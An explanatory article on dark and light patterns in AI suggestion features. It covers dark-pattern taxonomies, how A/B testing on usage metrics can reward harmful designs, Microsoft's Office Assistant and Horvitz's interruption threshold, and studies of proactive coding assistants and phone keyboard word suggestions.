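# Dark patterns and light patterns in AI product design: do suggestion features serve users or usage metrics?

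## What dark patterns, light patterns and usage metrics are

A dark pattern is an interface design that uses deception, pressure or obstruction to steer people towards what benefits the company at their expense. A light pattern openly steers people towards what they themselves want, and they can easily refuse it. Most research concerns shopping sites, subscriptions and privacy settings. The distinction also matters for AI products because they offer so much unasked. An email program finishes the user's sentence, a code editor proposes the next ten lines, and a chatbot ends its answer with another question. A suggestion feature is any part of a product that offers text, an action or an AI tool before the user asks for it.

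Suggestion features can save people a good deal of typing and searching. They also generate usage metrics, which are counts of how much people use a product or feature, such as clicks, daily users or minutes per session. A company that has spent heavily on AI wants to show that people use it, and these metrics are the easiest evidence. The counts usually rise when a feature helps people, but also when people open it by mistake or cannot get rid of it. Most of the terms for telling helpful features from unhelpful ones come from the study of dark patterns.

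### Where the name came from

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer with a doctorate in cognitive science, coined the term "dark patterns" in a blog post of 8 July 2010. Designers already used "antipattern" for bad design caused by laziness or error. *Dark Patterns* (2010) applied the new term to designs carefully crafted, with a good grasp of psychology, to trick people. Its examples included airlines that added insurance to the customer's basket unasked, companies that demanded a long-forgotten password before anyone could unsubscribe from their emails, and Facebook, which made it hard for people to move their content somewhere private. Brignull excluded outright scams and focused on tricks used by "above-board products and services".

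The website darkpatterns.org followed within weeks. Wikipedia's *Dark pattern* article dates the term to the site's registration on 28 July, but the blog post is twenty days older. Brignull has since renamed the site deceptive.design, and many researchers have changed their terminology too. *Theorizing Deception* (2024), a review of theory, gives two reasons for the change: "deceptive" is more accurate, and using "dark" to mean bad has racial overtones. The point about accuracy is doubtful. A pop-up that comes back every morning deceives nobody, yet people often complain of such pop-ups as dark patterns. In *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024) keep the old term for roughly this reason, since no other term in use covers both coercion and deceit.

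Brignull's original definition included the designer's intention, but the law has moved away from that. California's privacy statute applies to interfaces that substantially impair people's choices "regardless of a business's intent", as quoted in slides by Colin Gray that ACM, the Dutch authority for consumers and markets, has published. The change matters for AI features because the people who build them mostly believe in them, and evidence of a plan to trick anyone is rare.

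### Sorting the patterns

Lists of dark patterns multiplied over the following decade. Researchers made separate lists for games, privacy and mobile apps, and regulators added their own under new names. New lists are still appearing, including one for chatbots with 37 entries. Gray and colleagues took ten lists, five from academics and practitioners and five from regulators, and merged their 262 entries into one hierarchy of 64 types (65 according to the body of the paper).

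The hierarchy has three levels. The top level contains general strategies, the middle level contains angles of attack that each work against a particular user expectation, and the bottom level contains means of execution, which are concrete enough for a person or a program to find on a screen. Gray's slides trace one example through all three levels. The strategy is interface interference, the angle of attack is manipulating the visual choice architecture (the way a screen lays out the options), and the means of execution is false hierarchy. A cookie banner with a large coloured "Accept" beside a pale grey "Decline" would be an example of false hierarchy.

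| Strategy | What the design does | Some of the types |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it need be | Roach motel (easy to enter, hard to leave), privacy maze |
| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays information | Disguised ads, hidden costs, items slipped into the basket |
| Interface interference | Favours some actions on the screen, so that people miss others or get confused | Bad defaults, false hierarchy, trick questions |
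| Forced action | Makes people do something extra before they can carry on | Nagging, forced registration, auto-play |
| Social engineering | Plays on social pressure and mental shortcuts | Countdown timers, low-stock notices, confirmshaming (wording that shames people for declining) |

Several of these types could describe a suggestion feature. Nagging, which means interrupting the user's task with an unrelated one, applies easily, and so do bad defaults, a default being the setting that applies when the user chooses nothing. But matching a type on the list does little to show that a feature is harmful. The types also include personalization and cuteness, and a playlist made for one listener is personalized without being harmful. Calling a default bad also requires explaining what is wrong with it.

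### Grounds for objecting

Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, looked for a principle behind the lists but found none. They collected 19 definitions from research papers, bills and official reports. Ten mentioned neither a benefit to the company nor a harm to the user, and eight did not mention the designer's role. Some did not fit the examples given with them. For instance, a 2018 paper by Gray and others defined dark patterns as deceptive but included nagging, which need not be deceptive. There is still no agreement on how broad the definition should be. Mathur and his co-authors set out four grounds on which someone might object to a design, rather than proposing another definition.

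Individual welfare is the most familiar standard for judging dark patterns. The company benefits while the user loses money, privacy, or time, energy and attention spent needlessly, which Mathur and colleagues call cognitive burden. Researchers have seldom emphasized cognitive burden, but it is usually the harm that matters for suggestion features. One example in the paper is Instacart, a grocery delivery app that kept beeping on workers' phones until they accepted lower-paying jobs. Losses in welfare are hard to judge because they require a baseline for comparison, and users' preferences are unstable, hard to measure, and shaped by nearly all marketing. Effects also differ between users, since a suggestion that irritates one writer for half a second may save another a minute.

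Collective welfare concerns a design's effects on people other than the individual user. A design can weaken competition, as when Microsoft kept people from uninstalling Internet Explorer in Windows 98 the way they could other programs. It can also reduce trust. Shoppers who have learned to disbelieve "only two left" will also disbelieve an honest shop that has two left. Anyone who objects to a design on this ground has to weigh small harms to many people against benefits to others, and there is no agreed way to do that.

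A design may also defeat the purpose of a law, a ground that Mathur and his co-authors call regulatory objectives. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against practices that cause substantial injury if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and no larger benefit outweighs it. Legal rules are practical because researchers can turn them into checklists. *Dark Patterns and the EU Digital Services Act* (Ahuja, Gunawan and colleagues, 2026) matches 59 known dark patterns to the three kinds of autonomy violation that Article 25 of the Act prohibits. But explaining why the law should forbid a design still requires an appeal to welfare or autonomy.

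Autonomy is the right to act on one's own reasons. A design that gets people to choose what they would not otherwise have chosen is objectionable because it violates this right, even when the choice does them good or the design's overall benefits outweigh its harms. The vast majority of known dark patterns violate autonomy, including the endless scrolling and auto-play that keep people watching, but so do many other designs. Mathur and his co-authors concede that the autonomy criterion also covers designs with good outcomes, and that it assumes people choose carefully and are well informed, which few have the time to do.

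### Light patterns, bright patterns and nudges

A pension plan that enrols employees unless they object can improve their welfare without their exercising much autonomy. Many end up better off because most people leave a default alone, rather than because they decided to save.

Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, call such an arrangement a nudge. A nudge steers people in a particular direction but leaves them free to "go their own way". The definition doesn't require that the direction be good for the person, or that the person know about the steering. Thaler and Sunstein had well-meaning governments and employers in mind. *Dark Patterns* (Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) describes how businesses used the same psychological findings against their customers. This apparently surprised Thaler and Sunstein, who now call the harmful variety "sludge", meaning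 excessive or unjustified friction that wastes people's time or keeps them from things they need.

The phrase "light patterns" appears in Fulton's *How To Build Honest UIs And Help Users Make Better Decisions*, a 2016 article in Smashing Magazine, a publication for web designers. The article discusses apps that decide things for their users, which were in effect suggestion features. Google Now noted where people had parked and showed them football scores before they asked, and Spotify made each listener a weekly playlist. For Fulton, a light pattern keeps users informed and in control. The design is honest about what it does, accepts correction, and has an off switch that people can find. Google Now did fairly well by this standard, since users could correct individual cards or disable them all. Amazon's recommendations did badly, because customers could escape them only by logging out. Fulton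 could see why Amazon might prefer this, given an estimate that recommendations produced 35 percent of its product sales.

Fulton also counts automatic pension enrolment as a light pattern because it benefits people. That seems too generous. If nobody tells employees they have been enrolled, the arrangement benefits them but isn't open. It is a light pattern only if they know about it and can leave easily.

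A closely related term is "bright pattern", which *Promoting Bright Patterns* (Sandhaus, 2023) applies to designs that put the user's genuine goals ahead of both the business's aims and the user's own immediate desires. His standard example is the screen-time reminder on TikTok, which otherwise makes money when people keep watching. Fulton, by contrast, emphasizes openness and control. Sandhaus acknowledges that designers may be paternalistic when they protect people from their own desires, and he wonders whether companies add such features mainly to avoid regulation. Paternalism is much less of a concern if the user can turn the protection off. With that condition, a bright pattern is the same as a light pattern, whereas a nudge can be light or dark.

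### Broken expectations

Checking a design against a list of forbidden ones can never show that it is acceptable, because the list is always incomplete. Caragay, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Dark Patterns*, begin instead with what users expect. Their building block is the "concept", a unit of functionality with a clear purpose, such as a shopping cart or a subscription. People meet the same concept on many sites and learn how it behaves. Caragay and colleagues then compare three things: the concept the user expects, the concept the user observes on the screen, and the concept the software actually implements. A design is dark for a given user when two conditions hold together:

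1. The observed or the implemented concept differs from the expected one.
2. The difference benefits the designer or owner of the system, to the user's detriment.

Three shopping carts show how the conditions work. In the first, the shop adds items that the customer never picked. Customers don't expect this and may pay for things they do not want, so the design is dark. The shop could have shown the same items as recommendations, which people know how to ignore. The second cart reveals the cost of shipping only at the end. That is bad for the customer, but shopping carts usually work this way, so it does not meet the first condition. The third cart keeps a running total of shipping costs, which would also surprise customers, but would please them.

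A company that hides its cancellation page breaks users' expectations by making it hard to find something the software can do. A shop can also break them with an invented low-stock notice, where the screen looks exactly as users expect but the information is false. The test does not require anyone to prove what the designer intended or which mental weakness the design exploits. It is also more lenient about nudges than most tests. Caragay and colleagues do not count the routine attempt to sell an overpriced extended warranty as dark, because shoppers expect it.

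A shopping cart that shows shipping costs late avoids being classed as a dark pattern only because so many shops do the same. This is a weakness, because by the same reasoning an unwanted AI button would stop being dark once enough companies had added one. Caragay and colleagues' partial answer is to record the standard version of each concept in a catalogue and judge designs against that instead of against current habit. This is feasible for shopping carts, and they wrote such an entry. But an AI assistant in the margin of a document has no settled standard version, and its users have only their memory of how the program behaved before the last update.

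### Four questions to put to a suggestion feature

Most of what these frameworks have in common fits into four questions.

1. Does the user know what is happening?
2. Would they choose it on reflection?
3. How hard is it to refuse?
4. Who gains?

Sneaking and disguise take knowledge away from users, and Fulton's honesty is meant to secure it. For an AI feature, this includes knowing that a click will open a paid service or that the default has changed since yesterday.

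What users would choose on reflection is the nearest workable stand-in for autonomy and for genuine goals in Sandhaus's sense. It is also the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe the reflection. Indirect evidence can come from asking people, counting how many use a clearly visible off switch, or running a trial that gives the feature to only some people and comparing how the two groups' work went.

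Some features take more effort to refuse than others. Grey text that disappears when the writer keeps typing takes almost none. A prompt that returns daily takes little effort to dismiss each time, but a fair amount over a year. The effort also depends on the number of entry points, which are the buttons, menu items, keys and prompts that open a feature. Someone who doesn't want the feature may have to find and disable every one.

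A company's profit is not an objection in itself. If the user gains too, that is ordinary trade. If neither gains, the design is a mistake, one of Brignull's antipatterns. A design is suspect when the company gains and the user loses. Whether it is a dark pattern or merely a bad deal then depends on the answers about knowledge, choice and refusal.

### What companies count

Companies seldom have direct answers to these questions, but they do have usage metrics. Common ones are clicks, daily users and retention, which is the share of users who come back within a given time. For features that suggest text or code, another common metric is the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept.

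To choose between two designs, a company runs an A/B test, which shows the current design to one randomly chosen group of users and the changed design to another, then compares the metrics. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be a fluke must come from the change. Narayanan and colleagues report that large online services typically run dozens of these tests at once. They quote Douglas Bowman, a former Google designer, who complained in 2009 that a team was testing 41 shades of blue.

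An A/B test shows which version of a design produces more of whatever the company measures, and dark patterns produce a lot of it. *Dark Patterns*, Brignull's 2011 article in A List Apart, compares three forms that ask for permission to send marketing. The first has plainly labelled boxes for people who want the messages, and the second requires everyone to answer explicitly. The third is devious. It phrases its first box with a double negative and its second without one, so people who ignore both boxes give some permission, and so do people who tick both. Brignull expects this form to win the test. He reports no experiment, but his reasoning is hard to fault, because the form collects consent from confused people as well as willing ones.

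A team can create a dark pattern without intending to. In an example from Narayanan and colleagues, a test shows that a smaller "Sponsored" label on search results raises the click-through rate, the share of people who click after seeing a link. If the team adopts the smaller label, it has built a disguised advertisement that nobody proposed. Google once changed its labels in a way that made it hard for users to tell ads from ordinary results, and it retreated after complaints.

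As a remedy, Narayanan and colleagues suggest also judging every test on at least one long-term metric, such as retention. This is sensible, but it probably helps less than one would hope. People go back to a word processor because their documents are in it, whatever they think of a new button. The same article also lists addiction among the aims of dark patterns, and addictive products have high retention.

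The general principle is Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made the observation in 1975, about British monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it this wording. Clicks on a feature are some evidence that it is useful, as long as people click because they want it. Once a team's success depends on the number of clicks, the team has a motive to get them in other ways, and the easiest may have nothing to do with usefulness.

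### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A company sells a document editor with a button that opens an AI summary. The button is at the far end of the toolbar. Each day, 50 of every 1,000 users click it, all on purpose, and each summary saves its reader 60 seconds. A designer moves the button next to "Undo", which people use constantly. The company A/B tests the two positions, with clicks as the metric.

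| Per 1,000 users | Old position | Next to "Undo" |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 50 | 260 |
| Deliberate uses | 50 | 60 |
| Accidental clicks | 0 | 200 |
| Time saved by deliberate uses | 3,000 seconds | 3,600 seconds |
| Time lost to accidental clicks, at 5 seconds each | 0 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| Net time saved | 3,000 seconds | 2,600 seconds |

Clicks have gone up more than fivefold, but users have lost a net 400 seconds. Whether they gain or lose time depends on how long it takes to close the panel after an accidental click, while the click count is 260 either way. At 3 seconds, the accidental clicks would waste 600 seconds, exactly what the ten additional deliberate uses save. If closing the panel took less time than that, the move would be an improvement.

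It is less clear whether the new position is a dark pattern. The button is labeled accurately, and perhaps nobody at the company foresaw the accidental clicks, in which case it would be an antipattern under Brignull's original definition. The case for calling it a dark pattern becomes much stronger if someone sees in the logs that three quarters of the clicks last only a few seconds and keeps the button there because the total looks good in a quarterly report, even though the screen has not changed.

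The ten new deliberate users show that the button was too hard to find in its old position. A better design would have put it somewhere visible but away from "Undo". If that design had kept all 60 deliberate uses without the accidents, users would have saved 3,600 seconds, the most of any version, but it would have lost an A/B test on clicks by 60 to 260.

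## Microsoft's Office Assistant and the rule for when to interrupt

An assistant that appears unprompted can waste people's time even if they never click on it, so its designers have to decide when an interruption is worth it. Microsoft faced this problem with the Office Assistant, an animated helper that shipped with Office 97 in January 1997. Users could choose among several characters. The default was a paperclip with eyes, officially named Clippit, which nearly everyone called Clippy.

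Steven Sinofsky, who helped lead the development of Office 97, explains the thinking behind the Office Assistant in *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, a chapter of his online memoir *Hardcore Software*. Office had so many commands that people could not find them, and customers wrote in to request features it already had. Most people asked a colleague who had mastered the software, and Sinofsky's team wanted to build that "guru" into Office. The Assistant would answer questions in ordinary language, work out from recent actions where someone had gone wrong, and do both through a friendly character. Bill Gates, then chief executive, called the character a clown and liked to act out a user clicking "next" repeatedly until he just wanted it out of the way.

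The Assistant's most notorious trigger was the greeting of a letter. If someone started a new Word document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the Assistant said they seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. Sinofsky regards this trigger as the team's real mistake. Accepting the offer made things worse, because it opened a complicated series of dialog boxes with options that hardly anyone used.

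### The Lumiere prototype

Microsoft's research division had been working on the same problem since 1993. Its Lumiere project tried to infer what people were doing in a program and whether they would welcome help. The researchers, led by Eric Horvitz, showed the Office division a prototype for Excel in January 1994.

*The Lumière Project* (1998) describes an experiment that Horvitz, Breese and colleagues ran before building their models. Excel experts in a separate room watched a user's screen and typed advice, which the user thought came from an experimental help system. The experts could often work out what someone wanted, though with difficulty. Their bad advice misled users, who took it seriously even when it was wrong and started trying out the features it mentioned. The expert saw this, concluded that the guess had been right, and sent more advice of the same kind. A count of accepted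 suggestions would have been misleading in the same way. With practice the experts became more cautious and began their advice with phrases like "if you are trying to do x".

The prototype covered about 40 problems that people have with Excel. Its evidence included the user searching through several menus, undoing an action, closing a dialog box without using it, and pausing after a burst of activity. None of these is conclusive, since a person may pause because something unrelated distracted them. The prototype therefore combined them in a Bayesian network, a model of how different causes make each observation more or less likely. The network produced a probability for each problem and a separate probability that the user wanted help at that moment.

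When the second probability passed a threshold, a small window opened with a suggestion. Users could raise or lower the threshold with a slider in the window, called a "volume control". According to Horvitz's web page *Lumiere Project*, users could keep working without dismissing the window, which closed after a brief apology if they ignored it. The prototype then offered no more automatic help until its estimate of the most likely topics changed.

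### What shipped

Office 97 included only part of this.

| | Lumiere prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each program, with shallower models |
| Evidence | Patterns of actions over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| Memory of the user's skills | Yes | No |
| Typed questions | Weighed together with recent actions | Handled separately from recent actions |
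| Unasked help | When the probability passed the user's threshold | When a simple rule applied |

The probabilistic models were used only when people asked for help. Someone who clicked Print, cancelled, clicked Print again and then clicked on the character would get suggestions about printing. According to Sinofsky's Microsoft blog post *More about learning from the past*, people could also ask how to send Christmas cards to all their contacts, and the Assistant would point them to the "mail merge" feature. The unrequested tips came from a separate set of rules. When Horvitz's team heard about this plan, they worried that the tips would distract people.

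Sinofsky complains that the researcher behind the Bayesian technology later blamed the failure on Office using too little of that technology. He considers the Assistant as much the researchers' work as his own team's, and he thinks the AI of the time wasn't good enough for a product with so many commands. The researchers have the better case about what shipped, because their 1998 paper already recorded that Office had left out automatic help based on probability. But this doesn't show that Lumiere would have succeeded. Microsoft never tried it on millions of users, and handling 40 problems in one program is a much smaller task than handling all of Office.

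### Why people disliked it

Typing "Dear" and a name strongly suggests that someone is writing a letter, but not that they want help, since most people who own a word processor can write one. They are even less likely to want help after declining it, yet the Office Assistant kept offering. SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, an article on a site for historians of computing, reports that experienced users found the Assistant condescending and that even beginners tired of seeing the same suggestion. It cites Microsoft engineer Chris Pratley, who said the design was optimized for first-time use.

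This may explain why the early tests misled Microsoft. Sinofsky recalls that people in those tests praised the Assistant more often than anyone would now believe, although technically minded users were often hostile. A short test mostly captures first impressions, so it could miss Clippy's worst fault, which was repetition. Opinion remained divided after the release. *Clippy and User Experience* (2004) quotes Pratley, who thought that pleasing half the users was not enough when many of the other half strongly disliked the Assistant.

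Microsoft (2001) announced on 11 April that the Assistant would be off by default in the next version, Office XP. Users had always been able to turn it off, but according to Pratley it sometimes came back until Office XP fixed the problem. A Microsoft (2011) column for software developers points out that all the fuss had been about the default state of one checkbox. The character stayed in Office, switched off, for six more years.

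Clippy fits the description of nagging, but it seems to have been an antipattern rather than a dark pattern. Microsoft's main error was misjudging when people wanted help. Users could see what Clippy was, and Microsoft had little to gain from annoying them. Neither Sinofsky nor Horvitz mentions a target for how often the character appeared.

### Horvitz's threshold

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz set out a rule for making that judgment. His example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program Outlook. LookOut used the text of a message to estimate how likely the reader was to want to schedule something. If the likelihood was high enough, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Mutlu, a professor of interaction design, still taught the paper in 2026 as the foundational framework for such systems.

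Each of the four possible outcomes has a value for the user, which Horvitz calls its utility. *A* means that the program acts, *G* means that the user has the goal the action is meant to help with, and ¬ means "not".

| | Help wanted | Help not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Program acts | u(A, G) | u(A, ¬G) |
| Program does nothing | u(¬A, G) | u(¬A, ¬G) |

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants help. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

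- Acting: p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, ¬G)
- Doing nothing: p × u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A, ¬G)

The program should act if the first sum is larger. Only the differences between outcomes matter, so the rule has a shorter form. Let *g* be what the user gains from an interruption when help is wanted, which is u(A, G) − u(¬A, G). Let *c* be what an interruption costs when help is not wanted, which is u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G). Acting is better when p × g is greater than (1 − p) × c, which is the same as

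**p > c / (g + c)**

Suppose that wanted help saves 20 seconds and an unwanted interruption wastes 10 seconds. The program should then interrupt only if the probability that the user wants help is at least 10/30, or one in three.

The threshold changes with the situation. It rises when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, because an unwanted interruption is then more disruptive. It can fall when the user is in a hurry, because wanted help can then be more valuable. It also falls on a larger screen, where an unwanted window covers less of the user's work. Horvitz also measured how long people looked at a message before they opened the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those.

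A program can also ask before acting. Asking usually helps less than immediate action when help is wanted, but it does less harm when help isn't wanted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asking saves 15 seconds when help is wanted and wastes 3 when it isn't. Asking then beats doing nothing once *p*, the probability that help is wanted, exceeds 3/18, or about 0.17, and immediate action beats asking only above about 0.58. At a probability of 0.25, asking would save the user 1.5 seconds on average, while acting at once would waste 2.5. A suggestion that people can ignore with almost no effort can therefore appear quite often without doing harm. Email programs that complete sentences also use a confidence threshold to decide when to show a suggestion.

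### When the company also gains

Horvitz's rule counts only value to the user. The following extension is an illustration and does not come from his paper. Suppose the company gains a benefit *b* every time the assistant appears, whether or not anyone wants it. The benefit might be a higher usage figure or another chance to sell a subscription. To put it on the same scale, measure *b* as the number of seconds of users' time that the company would give up for one more appearance. The company comes out ahead when p × g − (1 − p) × c + b is greater than zero, so its threshold is

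**p > (c − b) / (g + c)**

With *g* at 20 seconds, *c* at 10 and *b* at 4, the threshold drops from 0.33 to 6/30, or 0.20.

| Probability that help is wanted | User's average gain | Company's sum | Better for the user | Better for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −5.5 seconds | −1.5 | Stay quiet | Stay quiet |
| 0.25 | −2.5 seconds | +1.5 | Stay quiet | Interrupt |
| 0.50 | +5 seconds | +9 | Interrupt | Interrupt |

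The company and its users disagree only when the probability is between 0.20 and 0.33. The company still counts every second its users lose, but if *b* rose to 10, the threshold would be zero and the assistant would interrupt no matter how unlikely users were to want it.

The harm is easy to miss in a trial. If half of an assistant's interruptions come at a probability of 0.25 and half at 0.50, users gain 1.25 seconds per interruption on average, so a comparison with having no assistant would show a benefit. But users would gain twice as much in total if the company dropped the first half. To find that out, the company would have to compare a more and a less frequent version of the same assistant. A slider like Lumiere's would also help, because users would set the threshold by what they themselves gain and lose from interruptions.

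### Trials of assistants that speak up unasked

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran roughly this comparison with 65 students who could program. Each student spent 20 minutes coding with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one of three assistants that also made unprompted suggestions. Two of these assistants offered three suggestions at a time after five seconds of inactivity, but no more than once every 20 seconds. They also offered suggestions immediately if a program produced an error. The third, "persistent" assistant waited only five seconds between sets of suggestions and showed five at a time.

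All three assistants increased the share of tests that the students' code passed, by 12 percent for the persistent version and by 12 and 18 percent for the two that made suggestions less often. But only 47 percent of those who had the persistent version preferred it to the ordinary chatbot, compared with 80 and 90 percent for the others. Students opened more suggestions per task with the persistent version than with the otherwise similar one (9.5 against 6.4) and copied fewer into their code (2.1 against 3.1), but neither difference was statistically significant. If the difference in opened suggestions is real, a company that used that count to choose a version would have chosen the one people liked least.

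Some of the productivity gain probably came from the assistants' ability to see the students' code, which the ordinary chatbot lacked. The comparison between frequent and less frequent suggestions avoids this problem, but the persistent version also lacked some of the instructions that guided the others, so timing may not be the only reason it was unpopular.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) found no significant gain in speed. Eighteen computer science students completed three tasks, one with an assistant that waited for requests and two with assistants that intervened. The triggers included running the program, pasting several lines of code, finishing a block of code, and 30 seconds of inactivity. Each time a student ignored an offer prompted by inactivity, the assistant added 30 seconds to the wait. Tasks took just under 17 minutes on average. With so few students,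 the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

Students found the two assistants that intervened much more disruptive than the one that waited, rating them 4.61 and 3.78 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.56. The version rated 3.78 showed where in the code the AI was working, but the difference between the two was not significant. Students engaged with 53 percent of the 398 interventions and ignored or did not notice 35 percent. Only 12 percent counted as disruptions, but that was evidently enough to make the assistants feel disruptive overall.

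Interventions after students had pasted or run code went well. Inactivity was a poor trigger, because students who had stopped typing were often thinking hard. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) points out that a writer's pause can likewise mean concentration, a lack of ideas or rereading. The two programming experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Newer models can offer better help, which raises *g*, but a pause is still ambiguous.

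*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professional programmers for five days of normal work. The study had no control group, and some of its researchers work for JetBrains, which makes the software being studied. Programmers opened 52 percent of the offers to review code they had just committed (saved as a finished change). They dismissed 62 percent of the offers that appeared after they rejected an AI edit. The designers had treated a rejected edit as a possible sign that the programmer needed more help, but one participant said these offers felt "like advertisement".

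## Word and search suggestions on phone keyboards

The Office Assistant appeared only after a trigger, but a phone keyboard usually refreshes its suggestions after every keystroke. Each suggestion is easy to ignore, so Horvitz's rule would allow it even when the user is fairly unlikely to want it. But people spend fractions of a second looking at suggestions, and that time adds up over a day of typing.

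### How a keyboard corrects and predicts

A fingertip is wider than a key on a phone, so the keyboard has to guess what the user meant to type. In outline, it works like this:

1. It records where each tap landed and estimates how well the taps fit each word in its dictionary, allowing for near misses.
2. It uses a language model to estimate how likely each word is, given the words before it.
3. It multiplies the two probabilities to get a score for each word.
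4. It shows the words with the highest scores in a bar above the keys. If the user finishes a word and a different word scores far higher than the letters on the screen, it replaces them.

If someone types "I'm going gome", the taps fit "home" and "gone" about equally well, because G is next to H and M is next to N. "Home" is much more likely after "I'm going", so the keyboard chooses it. The same four taps would produce "gone" after "She has already".

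The simplest language models count how often words and short sequences of words occur. Gboard, Google's keyboard, predicted words this way at first, according to the 2020 survey *Security and Privacy Preserving Deep Learning*. Google later trained a neural network to predict words.

Autocorrect and word prediction use the same scores but work differently. Autocorrect acts, in Horvitz's terms, by changing a word when the user presses space. It takes no attention when it is right, but the user has to notice and fix its mistakes. Word prediction asks, by offering completions of the current word or guesses at the next one, and changes the text only when the user taps one. Its mistakes do no damage, but people have to look away from the keys to use it.

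### Fewer keystrokes, more time

Quinn and Zhai (2016), in *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, had people copy text on a mobile keyboard that showed suggestions always, never, or only when their probability passed a threshold. When suggestions appeared more readily, people pressed fewer keys and liked the keyboard better, but took longer on average.

The experiment was small, with 17 participants who all had the same type of device (Kristensson, *Do you use predictive text?*). It also prevented typing errors (Roy, Berlioux and colleagues, *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy*, 2021), so suggestions could not save time by fixing them.

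People can press fewer keys and still lose time, as an invented example shows. Someone who types an eight-letter word at 0.25 seconds a key takes 2.0 seconds. If they instead type three letters, check the suggestion bar after each one (0.4 seconds a check), and tap the right word when it appears after the third letter (0.3 seconds), they use four keystrokes instead of eight but take 0.75 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 2.25 seconds.

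| What the user does | Keystrokes | Time at 0.25 seconds a key | Time at 1 second a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types the whole word | 8 | 2.00 seconds | 8.0 seconds |
| Types three letters, checks after each, taps the word | 4 | 2.25 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Types three letters, checks once, taps the word | 4 | 1.45 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Checks after each of three letters, finds nothing, types the rest | 8 | 3.20 seconds | 9.2 seconds |

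If users check the suggestion bar three times, it saves time only for those who take more than 0.3 seconds per key. Many keyboards also insert a space after a chosen word. If the example counts that space, typing the whole word and using the bar both take 2.25 seconds, so the user saves five keystrokes but no time.

In *How We Type with Word Suggestions*, Li and Feit (2025) tracked the eyes of regular users of suggestions as they typed on their own phones. People picked nothing in 68 percent of their checks, so they made about three checks for each word they picked. The keyboard's predictions explained only about half of the checks that ended without a pick. In 43.6 percent of cases, people looked at the correct word and then typed it by hand. Li and Feit conclude that checking slowed people down.

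Better habits in using word suggestions would speed up typing only slightly. In 2021, Kristensson, a professor of engineering at Cambridge, and a colleague simulated typists who took 0.26 seconds to type a key and 0.45 seconds to look at a suggestion and select it. The best strategy was to ignore the suggestion bar for words shorter than six letters and, for other words, to look at it after typing three letters. This was two words a minute faster than typing without suggestions, while the worst strategy was eight words a minute slower.

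### Do suggestions slow people down, or do slow typists use them?

The largest study of phone typing, *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019), used data from a website where people test their typing speed. The 37,370 volunteers each copied 15 sentences on their own phones. The site could not directly record which typing aids they used, so the researchers inferred this from sudden changes in the text. In a check with 15 people, this method correctly identified 90.9 percent of the times someone used a typing aid.

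Palin and colleagues also drew a subsample of 1,475 Americans that matched the US population in age and gender. The table gives average speeds in words per minute.

| Typing aids used | All volunteers | US subsample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 42.6 |
| Word prediction only | 32.8 | 35.4 |
| Autocorrect only | 43.4 | 46.1 |
| Both | 35.7 | 37.3 |

These results look very good for autocorrect and bad for word prediction, but in the US subsample neither group differed significantly from people who used no aids. Palin and colleagues also warn that the results are correlations. Slow typists have more reason to use the suggestion bar, and fast typists may tap carelessly because autocorrect will fix their mistakes.

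Lehmann and colleagues (2023), in *Typing Behavior is About More than Speed*, partly addressed this problem by accounting for each person's natural typing speed. Among 15,162 users, slower typists used suggestions more often, but using them also slowed those typists down. Slow typists' preference for the suggestion bar therefore explains only part of the gap. Some experimental evidence also favors autocorrect. Roy and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Nikola Banovic and others in which people typed faster and made more mistakes when autocorrect was more accurate.

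Most of these studies asked people to copy sentences, which people rarely do on a phone. When Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had people write their own captions for images, suggestions did increase typing speed, though less for faster typists. Suggestions also made the captions shorter and more predictable, so the faster typing was not a pure gain. Still, the speed increase is a good reason not to conclude that the suggestion bar slows everyone down in everyday use.

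### How accurate suggestions have to be

Better predictions might seem to solve the problem. To test this, Roy and colleagues defined accuracy as the largest share of keystrokes that a user could save by picking every correct suggestion as soon as it appeared:

**accuracy = greatest possible number of keystrokes saved / number of characters**

The phrase "the rationale behind the decision" has 34 characters, counting a space after each word. If the right words appear early enough to save 17 of the 34 keystrokes, accuracy is 0.5.

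Researchers assigned 36 people to word suggestions with an accuracy of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and had each person type on a computer, a tablet and a phone. The software had each phrase in advance, so it could control exactly when the right word appeared. At 0.9, people saved 62 percent of keystrokes on the phone and 55 percent on the tablet, but barely 15 percent on the computer. At 0.1 and 0.5, they saved only about 15 percent of the keystrokes they could have saved.

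Averaged across devices, typing speed rose from 38.2 words a minute when suggestion accuracy was 0.1 to 50.4 when it was 0.9. But most people still typed more slowly with suggestions than they had without them at the start of the session. Only slow typists who got very accurate suggestions typed faster. The fastest typist slowed by 79 words a minute while trying to use suggestions that were almost always wrong.

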